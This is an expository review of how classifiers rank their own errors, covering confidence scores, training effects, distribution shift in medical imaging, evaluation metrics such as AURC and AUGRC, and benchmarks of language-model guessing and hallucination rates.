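Although mixing labels can harm failure detection, Zhu and colleagues reported that OpenMix, a label-mixing method they introduced in 2023, improved it. OpenMix blends training images with foreign images that belong to none of the classes. The method splits the target between the training image's class and an extra class for foreign content, so the network learns to be less confident as foreign content makes up more of the image. They found no gain from simply training the network to be uncertain about foreign images.

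### Label smoothing in downloaded networks

Xia and colleagues also propose label smoothing as one reason so many accurate networks did badly in the surveys by Galil and colleagues and by Cattelan and Silva. They found it in the published training code for EfficientNet, EfficientNet-V2, ConvNeXt, the transformers Swin and DeiT, and various networks in the Torchvision library. EfficientNet-V2-XL and ConvNeXt-Base both improved greatly with the $p$-norm score, as expected of networks trained with label smoothing.

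The best vision transformers have good MSP rankings and do not benefit from the $p$-norm score. Galil and colleagues list label smoothing among the training settings of some of them, which would make those models exceptions to the explanation. But Xia and colleagues could not confirm the use of label smoothing in the original papers or code, and if the models were trained without it, their results would fit the explanation too.

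This evidence is weaker than that from the training runs, because Xia and colleagues did not check every network in the two surveys, and the networks they did check differ in many ways besides label smoothing. The recipes for EfficientNet-V2, ConvNeXt and DeiT combine label smoothing with mixup or a variant, so either technique could have harmed the ranking. Retraining EfficientNet-V2-XL with and without each technique would show how much each one contributes to its poor ranking. For now, Xia and colleagues have shown that label smoothing worsens ranking in the networks they trained, and it probably does the same in many of the networks that developers download.

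### Training networks to detect failures

Some training methods harm the ranking, but others might improve it. Corbière and colleagues proposed one in 2019, based on the true-class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 84% for cat and 11% for fox. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.84 whichever animal the photograph shows, but the true-class probability is 0.84 if it shows a cat and 0.11 if it shows a fox. A true-class probability above 0.5 guarantees that the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. A true-class probability below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, guarantees that the prediction is wrong.

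Nobody knows the right class when the classifier is in use, so a second network has to estimate the true-class probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the right class. The developer trains the classifier, freezes it, and then trains the second network on the same images to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, so any improvement comes from the ranking.

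*Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2021) found that the estimated true-class probability was only slightly better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at detecting errors on CIFAR-10. For a classifier with 92.2% accuracy, failure AUROC was 91.5% with the MSP and 92.1% with the estimated true-class probability. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions accepted fell from 47.5% to 44.9%.

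A second network trained to detect a classifier's errors has few errors to learn from, because a good classifier gets most of its training images right. The second network can achieve a low loss by labeling almost every prediction as correct. On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy loss to train such a network on a vision transformer's predictions. It identified 99.99% of the correct predictions but only 0.02% of the incorrect ones.

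Their steep slope loss makes trusting an error more expensive. Let $z$ be the second network's output, which should be high if the prediction is right, and let $o$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is

$$\ell = o\left(e^{-\alpha^{+} z/(1+|z|)} - e^{-\alpha^{+}}\right) + (1-o)\left(e^{\alpha^{-} z/(1+|z|)} - e^{-\alpha^{-}}\right)$$

The signs of $z$ here follow Luo and colleagues' verbal description because their printed formula reverses them. The constants $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$ set the largest possible penalties. For transformers, they used values of 1 and 3, which limit the penalty to 2.4 for doubting a correct prediction and 20 for trusting a wrong one.

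On ImageNet, the steep slope loss gave the highest failure AUROC, averaged over three runs, for every combination of second network and classifier.

| Second network | Classifier | Cross-entropy | True-class probability | Steep slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Vision transformer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 73.7% |
| Vision transformer | ResNet-50 | 51.2% | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | 53.4% | 55.6% | 64.3% |
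| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 52.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The comparison leaves out the classifiers' own MSP. In the survey by Galil and colleagues, the MSP had a failure AUROC of at least 77% on all 523 ImageNet networks. The classifiers differ, so this evidence is indirect, but a developer would probably have detected more errors with the MSP than with any of these second networks. Luo and colleagues included the MSP in their CIFAR-10 comparison, where the steep slope loss reached 92.2%, only 0.7 points higher than the MSP.

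Later benchmarks also give little reason to prefer specialised scores. Rabanser and Papernot included the MSP in their tests because Jaeger and colleagues had found it hard to beat. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues of DeepGamblers and SelectiveNet, which train a network with an extra output for rejecting inputs. Rejecting inputs based on the trained networks' MSP worked better than using the extra output. The special training may therefore still be useful when the MSP replaces the score designed for it.

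The more convincing gains come from changing how the whole network trains, as in the flat-minima training of Zhu and colleagues, or from combining several versions of it, as in averaging five networks. The latter requires five times the training and five runs for every prediction.

In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra training by saving copies of one network as it learns. The method lowers its confidence in a prediction if the earlier copies disagreed with the final one. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks for image classification, regression and time series. A developer who downloads only the finished network can't use the method because it needs the saved copies.

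## Failure detection on changed data and in medical imaging

Most of the comparisons so far tested classifiers on data from the same source as their training data. In use, the data often change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Such a difference from the training data is called a distribution shift. It usually lowers accuracy, and it also changes the error rate at a given rejection threshold, so a larger share of the answers a system accepts can be wrong without any visible warning.

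### Why an old threshold stops working

Let $w(s)$ be the share of accepted predictions that have confidence $s$, and let $e(s)$ be the error rate among them. The selective risk at threshold $t$ is then

$$\text{selective risk}(t) = \sum_{s \geq t} w(s)\, e(s)$$

A shift can change the share of accepted predictions at each confidence level or the error rate at each level. Suppose a system accepts predictions with confidence 0.99 and 0.90, which have error rates of 1% and 10%. If 90% of the accepted predictions are at the higher level, the selective risk is 1.9%. On blurrier images, that share might fall to 50%, which would raise the selective risk to 5.5% even though the confidence scores are still perfectly calibrated. If the blur also raises the two error rates to 5% and 20%, the selective risk reaches 12.5%. A higher threshold would still help because the more confident predictions are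 still more reliable, but the developer needs labelled images from the new source to choose it.

Cattelan and Silva measured how much a shift in the data degrades a ResNet-50's performance, using two variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the original test images, at five levels of severity. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. The last two columns of the table give the largest coverage at which accuracy on accepted predictions returns to the original 80.8%.

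| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage with the MSP | Coverage with the $p$-norm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 80.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% |

The network's accuracy fell by 11 points even on data deliberately designed to reproduce the original. A user who had accepted every prediction because a 19% error rate was tolerable would face an error rate of 41% at severity 2 and 73.5% at severity 5. The $p$-norm score still outperformed the MSP, although Cattelan and Silva tuned it only on clean images.

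Statistical guarantees on the error rate don't solve this problem, because they assume that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones. *ShiftGuard* chose thresholds with a bound similar to that of Geifman and El-Yaniv. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a target of at most 5% errors, its MSP threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.1% of its predictions on those images were wrong. The study included no experiments on shifted images.

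### Corrupted inputs, new subtypes and new classes

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish shifts by what changes in the input. In a corruption shift, the content stays the same but image quality drops, through blur, noise or poor lighting. In a sub-class shift, the input belongs to a known class but is of a variety missing from the training data, such as a greyhound shown to a classifier that learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels. In both cases the correct label is one of the classifier's classes, so the classifier may still predict it.

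In a new-class shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the classifier can predict, so every prediction is a failure. For example, a dog-and-cat classifier can only label a picture of a lorry as a dog or a cat.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, adapt these categories to medicine. An acquisition shift occurs when images come from a new clinic with different scanners and procedures. A manifestation shift occurs when a disease appears in a form the classifier has not seen. To create a manifestation shift, they trained a classifier to separate benign from malignant skin lesions without showing it two subtypes, then tested it on those subtypes. The two were benign "keratosis-like" lesions and malignant actinic keratoses.

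### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, separates inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't. It differs from failure detection because a classifier can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one.

Suppose a classifier receives 800 ordinary photographs and gets 40 of them wrong. It also receives 200 unusual images. A perfect outlier detector gives every unusual image a low score and every ordinary photograph the same high score. Its value as a failure detector depends on what the unusual images are:

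| The 200 unusual images | Errors on them | Failure AUROC of the outlier detector | Right answers lost by rejecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs of known classes | 60 | 72% | 140 |
| Objects from unknown classes | 200 | 92% | 0 |

With blurred photographs, the detector removes 60 errors but also rejects 140 correct answers. With unknown classes, it removes 200 errors without rejecting any correct answers. In both cases it misses all 40 errors on the ordinary photographs.

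Jaeger and colleagues therefore object to studies that promise to detect failures but evaluate scores on outlier detection. Such an evaluation penalises a high score on a blurred photograph that the classifier recognises correctly, even though a user would want the score to be high in that case. They argue that a study of a particular classifier's errors should label each prediction as right or wrong and test the score against those labels.

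### Rivals of the MSP on natural and medical images

FD-Shifts, the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built on this principle, covers all three types of shift. Its six datasets, which Traub and colleagues later used to compare AURC with AUGRC, include small photographs, house numbers, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and images of tissue samples from several hospitals. The benchmark compares the MSP with other functions of the classifier's outputs, Monte Carlo dropout, scores that need special training, and distance measures from outlier detection. It scores every method by AURC, so that none gains by adding errors that are easy to detect.

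The MSP was the best method overall, at or near the top on unchanged data, corrupted images and new subtypes. Its main weakness was on new classes, where scores designed for outlier detection can do better. This fits the example above, since an unusual input guarantees a wrong answer only when it belongs to a new class.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar result without deliberately shifting the data. They tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores included the MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, averages of several networks, the trust score, and ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the true-class probability. Some earlier studies had compared Monte Carlo dropout with a network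 trained without dropout. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their networks with dropout, so this difference could not distort the comparison.

None of the other eight scores consistently beat the MSP. Averaging networks raised accuracy, for example from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, but did not reliably improve the ranking. The trust score did well on some datasets but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal features separated the classes less clearly. Repeating most of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same overall result.

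The MSP was still far from sufficient. Failure AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but a threshold that kept 80% of the correct predictions also accepted a large share of the wrong ones on most datasets. The results also differ in reliability because the retina test set had 42,670 images and the breast ultrasound test set had only about 156.

Bungert and colleagues then applied the FD-Shifts approach to four biomedical tasks with deliberate shifts. The table gives AURC (lower is better), averaged over three training runs. "DeepGamblers training" means that the network was trained with DeepGamblers but scored by its MSP, averaged over dropout runs. "Learned confidence" is a 2018 method by DeVries and Taylor that trains the network to output its own confidence.

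| Data | MSP | MSP with dropout runs | DeepGamblers training | ConfidNet | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, unchanged | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 0.231 | 0.221 | 0.244 | 0.228 | 0.235 |
| Skin lesions, unchanged | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Skin lesions, new subtypes | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.455 |
| Cell microscopy, unchanged | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.075 | 0.219 | 0.129 |
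| Cell microscopy, new batches | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.332 | 0.619 | 0.514 |
| Lung nodules, unchanged | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Lung nodules, new subtypes | 0.121 | 0.115 | 0.129 | 0.157 | 0.202 |

DeepGamblers training gave the lowest AURC on unchanged data in three of the four tasks, but it was worse than the plain MSP in all four shifted rows of the table. It kept a small advantage on corrupted microscopy images, at 0.543 against 0.556. Learned confidence was the best method on new subtypes of skin lesions and the worst on new subtypes of lung nodules.

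Averaging the MSP over dropout runs was the most dependable improvement. Its published results for skin lesions are identical to those of the plain MSP, so the evidence for it comes from the other three tasks. Higher accuracy may explain part of the gain.

None of the methods made the skin-lesion classifier safe on unfamiliar subtypes. Its AURC of 0.493 on this two-class problem means that, averaged over all coverages, about half of the accepted answers were wrong.

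The same score could also work well on one version of a shift and poorly on another. Learned confidence beat every other method when the new skin images came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, but fell behind when they came from the Hospital Clinic in Barcelona. Monte Carlo dropout worsened the results on darkened chest X-rays and improved them on brightened ones. A test at one new clinic is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work at another.

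### How far the ranking survives

A shift in the data makes the old threshold unreliable, but the ranking of predictions by confidence may still be useful. Cattelan and Silva compared their networks on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, using the $p$-norm score where it helped and the MSP elsewhere. All of them had worse normalised AURC on ImageNetV2, but the networks that ranked their errors best on the original images also did so on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.983 between the two sets of results.

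They attribute the decline to the loss of accuracy. Less accurate networks already had worse normalised AURCs on ordinary ImageNet, and the results on shifted data, including those of six networks on ImageNet-C, followed the same pattern. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a shift further damages the confidence score. Part of the decline may also come from the slight dependence of normalised AURC on the error rate.

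In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified every X-ray as showing or not showing each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

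A network flags a finding when its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$ chosen on NIH images. The confidence in that decision is the distance between the two on the log-odds scale:

$$\text{margin} = \left|\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right|$$

The flagging thresholds transferred badly. DenseNet-121 found 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8%, or one case in 121, at Stanford. It still gave the patient with edema a higher probability than the patient without it in 83% of pairs, but almost all the edema cases fell below the old threshold. Rejection thresholds, which determine whether to accept an answer rather than what the answer is, fail for the same reason.

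The margin still detected errors only modestly well. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. For DenseNet-121, the margin's failure AUROC for separating right from wrong flags was 64.6% at the NIH, 60.7% at Stanford and 68.5% in Hanoi. The network also recognised the findings less well at Stanford and better in Hanoi than at the NIH, so error detection and classification changed in the same direction, as in the ImageNet results. However, this comparison covers only three sites, and the NIH labels came from automated readings of radiology reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably right.

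Keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins reduced the share of false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%. This would help a hospital with limited time for review, but many of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

### Adding a second signal to confidence

Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether saliency maps could improve on the margin. A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a prediction, and a doctor might distrust a diagnosis if the hottest regions lie outside the chest. They measured this by dividing the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5.

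They combined this number with the margin and a check on whether the network gave the same answer for a mirrored X-ray. They fitted the combination on NIH patients and applied it unchanged elsewhere. The table shows how much the heatmap changed failure AUROC for flagged findings.

| Site | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | +0.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Stanford | −0.9 points | +0.5 points |
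| Hanoi | −2.3 points | +0.2 points |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 1.1 points at any site. The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relation between heatmaps and errors reversed. At the NIH, heat concentrated on the chest was associated with slightly more wrong flags after accounting for the other signals, so the fitted combination gave it a negative weight. In Hanoi, it was associated with more correct flags. Refitting the combination on local labels corrected the sign but did not clearly improve the results. Wrong flags, like correct ones, are often based on strong evidence inside the chest, so a plausible heatmap is poor evidence that a flag is correct.

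Distance in a network's feature space, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits, is another candidate for detecting failures. *ShiftGuard* tested it on unchanged CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 that was 92.9% accurate. The MSP had a failure AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 82.2% for the distance to the average features of the predicted class. Combining that distance with the MSP and entropy gave 88.1%, worse than the MSP alone. The 5,000 predictions rated most trustworthy included 34 errors under the combination and 8 under the MSP. The study used one training run and a very simple distance, so it doesn't rule out better distances or better ways of combining the scores.

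Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a combination that does help, though only slightly. Their explanation for earlier disappointments is that most of what a feature distance measures is how clearly the input belongs to one class, which the MSP already reflects. Their method, CANARY, removes that part first:

1. Collect the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
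2. Remove those directions from the features of a new input, leaving a residual.
3. Measure the distance from this residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance and the MSP into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference.
5. Combine the two percentiles with a weight chosen on clean images.

If $s_m$ is the percentile score from the MSP and $s_r$ the one from the residual, both higher for more typical inputs, the final score is

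$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The best weight $w$ was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the MSP always dominated.

Shin and Kim compared 20 scores on the same predictions from five ImageNet networks. They tested each network on the 75 versions of ImageNet-C, on ImageNet-A (natural photographs that are hard for classifiers) and on ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions), for a total of 385 combinations of network and test set. In the table, SIRC combines the MSP with the size of a feature residual, fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes, and RMDS compares an input's features with the average features of each class.

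| Score | Combinations where it was the best of 20 | Combinations where it at least matched the MSP | Largest increase in excess AURC over the MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 308 | 382 | 0.0001 |
| SIRC with residual | 35 | 289 | 0.015 |
| Trust score | 16 | 130 | 0.046 |
| fDBD | 16 | 53 | 0.026 |
| RMDS | 2 | 34 | 0.353 |

Most methods that beat the MSP on one shift failed to do so on others. The trust score and fDBD were each the best of all 20 scores in 16 combinations but did worse than the MSP in most of the combinations tested. The type of network mattered as much as the type of shift. RMDS had an average failure AUROC across the shifted sets of 82% on a ConvNeXt but only 50%, no better than chance, on a vision transformer. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, fDBD had a higher average than both the MSP and CANARY, which shows how much a ranking of methods can depend on the benchmark.

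CANARY is the exception in this comparison, but its gains were small. Its average failure AUROC was higher than the MSP's by 0.1 points on the vision transformer, 0.5 on ConvNeXt and 0.9 on EfficientNet-B4. The gain was larger where the MSP was weaker. For two versions of the same vision transformer that differed only in their final training, the gain was 0.42 points on the one with the worse MSP and 0.08 on the other.

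The 20 scores did not include the $p$-norm score, which also helps most when the MSP is weak. A developer might get much of CANARY's benefit from the logits alone. Comparing the two scores on the same shifted images would test this, and combining them might help more if the feature residual contains information that the logits lack.

Neither score can be expected to catch an input that looks like a typical member of the wrong class. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit for CANARY, and Bungert and colleagues found real examples. Some malignant lesions from the New York centre were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data, and the classifier confidently labelled them benign. Reducing such errors may require more varied training data or another source of information about the patient.

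### Confident errors after a model update

A classifier's inputs can also shift when the software that supplies them changes. Many safety filters for language models are small classifiers that read an embedding, a list of numbers that a larger model uses to represent a text. If developers update the larger model, the same text may get a different embedding.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated changed data with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from two small Qwen language models, then added random noise to the test embeddings. Without noise, the classifier scored the toxic comment higher in 85% to 90% of pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. With noise of size 0.028 in each coordinate, that fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. These percentages are AUROCs for separating toxic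 from harmless comments, not for detecting the classifier's failures.

Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. The classifier's confidence depends only on an embedding's distance from the class boundary, and random noise can push an embedding well past the boundary onto the wrong side. An operator who monitored average confidence could therefore miss the drop in accuracy.

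The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest, however. They describe noise of size 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree. Their formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, and the total length of the noise is then about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

The original embedding has length 1, so the typical rotation is about 31 degrees. The paper also reports a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is surprising because adding the same vector should move nearly all the scores together and barely change their order.

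The experiment shows that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but it did not include a real model update, so it does not show how often updates cause this. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings harder to classify, but their instruction-trained model had 4 billion parameters and the comparison model had 0.6 billion, so the difference could equally come from size. They recommend retraining the filter after every update and checking it on newly labelled examples. Chapagai and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to reset their thresholds on a local labelled sample before using a classifier.

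## The arguments for reporting a second measure beside accuracy

Accuracy counts all of a classifier's answers, but a user who rejects the doubtful ones relies only on the rest. Ao and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the Trust Index beside accuracy, and the same reasoning supports other measures of error detection. It has four premises:

1. Users can reject doubtful answers.
2. The benefit of rejecting them depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones.
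3. Accuracy does not determine ranking quality.
4. Developers improve what they report.

If all four are true, a classifier with good accuracy can rank its errors badly without its users noticing, and its developers have little reason to fix the ranking. Reporting a second measure would solve both problems.

### How well the premises hold

Users can reject answers only if someone else can handle the rejected inputs. A weather forecaster who must issue a forecast every day, for example, cannot reject any. The reviewer also has to be more accurate than the classifier on the rejected inputs, which are often the hard ones. If the classifier would have been right on 60% of them and the reviewer is right on 55%, rejection adds errors, however good the confidence ranking is.

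The benefit of rejecting predictions depends on both the quality of the ranking and the number of errors there are to catch. If a classifier with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 predictions and the system rejects 100 of them, a random ranking removes about 10 errors and a perfect one removes all 100. With 99.9% accuracy, there is only one error to remove. A second measure therefore matters less for such a classifier, unless each error has serious consequences.

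The third premise has the strongest evidence. Accuracy was almost unrelated to failure AUROC among the 523 networks that Galil and colleagues tested. However, using a better confidence score than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) removes much of the variation in ranking.

The claim that developers improve what they report has less support. The adoption of label smoothing fits this claim, since the technique often raises accuracy but harms ranking. But it doesn't show that developers would have chosen differently if they had been reporting ranking quality.

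Even if all four premises are true, they don't determine which measure to report. The most accurate model doesn't always have the highest Trust Index, but this shows only that the two measures differ. Failure AUROC, AURC and the largest coverage at a given error limit can also disagree with accuracy, so the argument supports reporting them as much as it supports reporting the Trust Index.

### Comparing models after repair

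One objection is that poor ranking is mostly a fault of the confidence score, which a developer can replace. After Cattelan and Silva replaced the score for 84 networks, accuracy almost completely determined the networks' order by AURC. On this view, developers should repair the score and then compare networks by accuracy.

But a developer has to measure the ranking to find out whether a network needs the repair. EfficientNet-V2-XL needed it, and its accuracy didn't show this. The repair also requires the logits or the full set of probabilities, which a company that buys access to a system may not receive.

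The objection is more convincing for research, where a comparison of network designs may otherwise show only how well the MSP suits each one. The developer of a published network can report the ranking both with the MSP and after the repair. The first figure describes what users get by default, and they can judge from the difference whether the repair is worth doing.

### One joint score or two separate numbers

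A second number also creates a problem when one method has higher accuracy and another has higher failure AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a single ranking must then decide how to weight the two, which is not simple. They prefer AURC because, in their view, researchers should evaluate a classifier and its confidence score as one system. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* accepts this reasoning but replaces AURC with AUGRC.

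A joint score still applies a weighting, but the user no longer chooses it. Both AURC and AUGRC give 5% coverage the same importance as 95% coverage, which few users would do. The two scores also differ in how much they penalise a confident error. The monotonicity requirement of Traub and colleagues does not specify how much accuracy and ranking should each count.

Galil and colleagues object that a joint score makes it hard to tell what has improved. A better AURC may come from fewer errors, from better ranking or from both. The same problem affects AUGRC, as these three hypothetical classifiers show:

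| Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 0.018 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.018 |
| 95% | 65% | 0.018 |

The first classifier makes three times as many errors as the last, but its errors are much easier to find. Its developer should work on accuracy, while the developer of the last one should look for a better confidence score. Accuracy and failure AUROC together show which improvement each classifier needs, but AUGRC alone does not. If every error counts equally, a reader can calculate AUGRC from the other two measures, so reporting them separately loses no information.

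Reporting accuracy beside failure AUROC also addresses the worry that a training method may raise its failure AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues agree that reporting both makes this visible.

A joint score such as AURC is more useful in a benchmark, where researchers need to rank many confidence scores. With a few exceptions, Jaeger and colleagues use the same network design and training procedure for all the scores, so a difference in AURC comes mainly from the confidence score and any effect it has on training. Someone choosing between finished networks can't hold the design and training constant, and so needs the separate numbers more.

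### Operating points and the risk-coverage curve

A user cannot tell from a joint score or a pair of numbers how a classifier will perform at a particular threshold. A hospital that has fixed its threshold needs the selective risk at that threshold. Researchers developing a method need a score that covers all thresholds because, as Traub and colleagues warn, a result at one threshold can be misleading about the method as a whole.

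Publishing the risk-coverage curve serves both groups. If one model has lower selective risk at every coverage, it is better for every user who considers all errors equally harmful. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the user's requirements. A short table of the largest coverage at error rates such as 1%, 2% and 5% would give most users what they need, and it would have revealed EfficientNet-V2-XL's problem immediately.

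A curve doesn't fit into a leaderboard column, but developers can report accuracy and one other number in the leaderboard and publish the curve with the model.

### A cost example

The right choice of model can depend on what a rejection costs. Take classifiers P and Q again, with ten predictions each. P makes one error, at position 3 in its confidence ranking, and Q makes two, at positions 9 and 10. Suppose every accepted error costs \$100, and a reviewer who never errs charges a fixed fee for each rejected input. The total cost is

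$$\text{cost} = 100 \times \text{accepted errors} + \text{fee} \times \text{rejected inputs}$$

For each fee, the user sets the threshold that gives the lowest total.

| Fee per review | P: predictions accepted | P: cost | Q: predictions accepted | Q: cost | Cheaper classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | 2 | \$40 | 8 | \$10 | Q |
| \$20 | 10 | \$100 | 8 | \$40 | Q |
| \$50 | 10 | \$100 | 8 | \$100 | equal |
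| \$80 | 10 | \$100 | 8 | \$160 | P |

With Q, the user pays for two reviews and has no errors left. With P, the user would have to pay for eight reviews to remove the single error, which is worthwhile only if a review costs less than \$12.50. If reviews cost more than that, the user accepts all ten predictions and pays \$100 for the error. Q is therefore cheaper when a review costs less than \$50, half the cost of an error, and P is cheaper when a review costs more.

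P ranks above Q on accuracy at every fee, but below Q on the Trust Index, failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC. A user can't tell from any of these measures that the better choice changes at a fee of \$50, but can work it out from the risk-coverage curves and the two costs.

Galil and colleagues conclude that the application should determine the measure, and that researchers with no particular application in mind should look at several. Users may not know exactly how to weigh an error against a review, such as a missed tumour against a second reading, but a rough estimate is often enough. In this example, the user only needs to know whether a review is more or less than half as bad as an error.

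### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

The same dispute has arisen over language models, which can decline a question by answering "I don't know". An image classifier names a class for every input and the system rejects some of the answers afterwards, so rejection doesn't affect the reported accuracy. But when a language model declines, it gives no answer to grade, and most tests score that the same as a wrong answer.

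Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring by accuracy alone encourages models to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a person's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point.

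"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

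Their proposed solution is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is the same as $p > t$. With a target of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with a target of 0.9 it is 9 points. For a target of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, not the 2 printed in the paper. This is Chow's rule again, with the target in place of one minus the cost of a rejection.

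Stating the target also avoids the need for one penalty that suits every use. Kalai and colleagues agree that a penalty would ideally reflect the real harm of an error, but this harm varies between applications and users. If the test doesn't state its penalty, a model that abstains often will do better under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains will do better under others, so neither is best in general. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust how often it abstains and be the best at every target.

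Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a separate measure is enough. A model that declines to answer when it should will do well on a new test for false answers but lose points on all the established tests that grade by accuracy. They would therefore change how the main benchmarks score answers. This objection is serious for language models but applies less to image classifiers, where a developer can often improve the confidence score without changing any predictions, and so without lowering accuracy.

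However, their proof concerns the best strategy for a given test and does not show how strongly benchmarks influence training. Language models released in autumn 2026 differed greatly in how often they guessed, although their developers faced many of the same benchmarks. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to train against guessing, even though benchmarks may encourage it.

### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

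Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that reports guessing separately from accuracy. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates language models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that it did not answer correctly:

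$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{declined questions}}$$

A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports this rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and an accuracy of 48%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, and the limits for GPT-6.2 Astra follow from its accuracy being higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's.

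| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Share of attempted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | above 58% | 59% | at most 25% | at least 70% |

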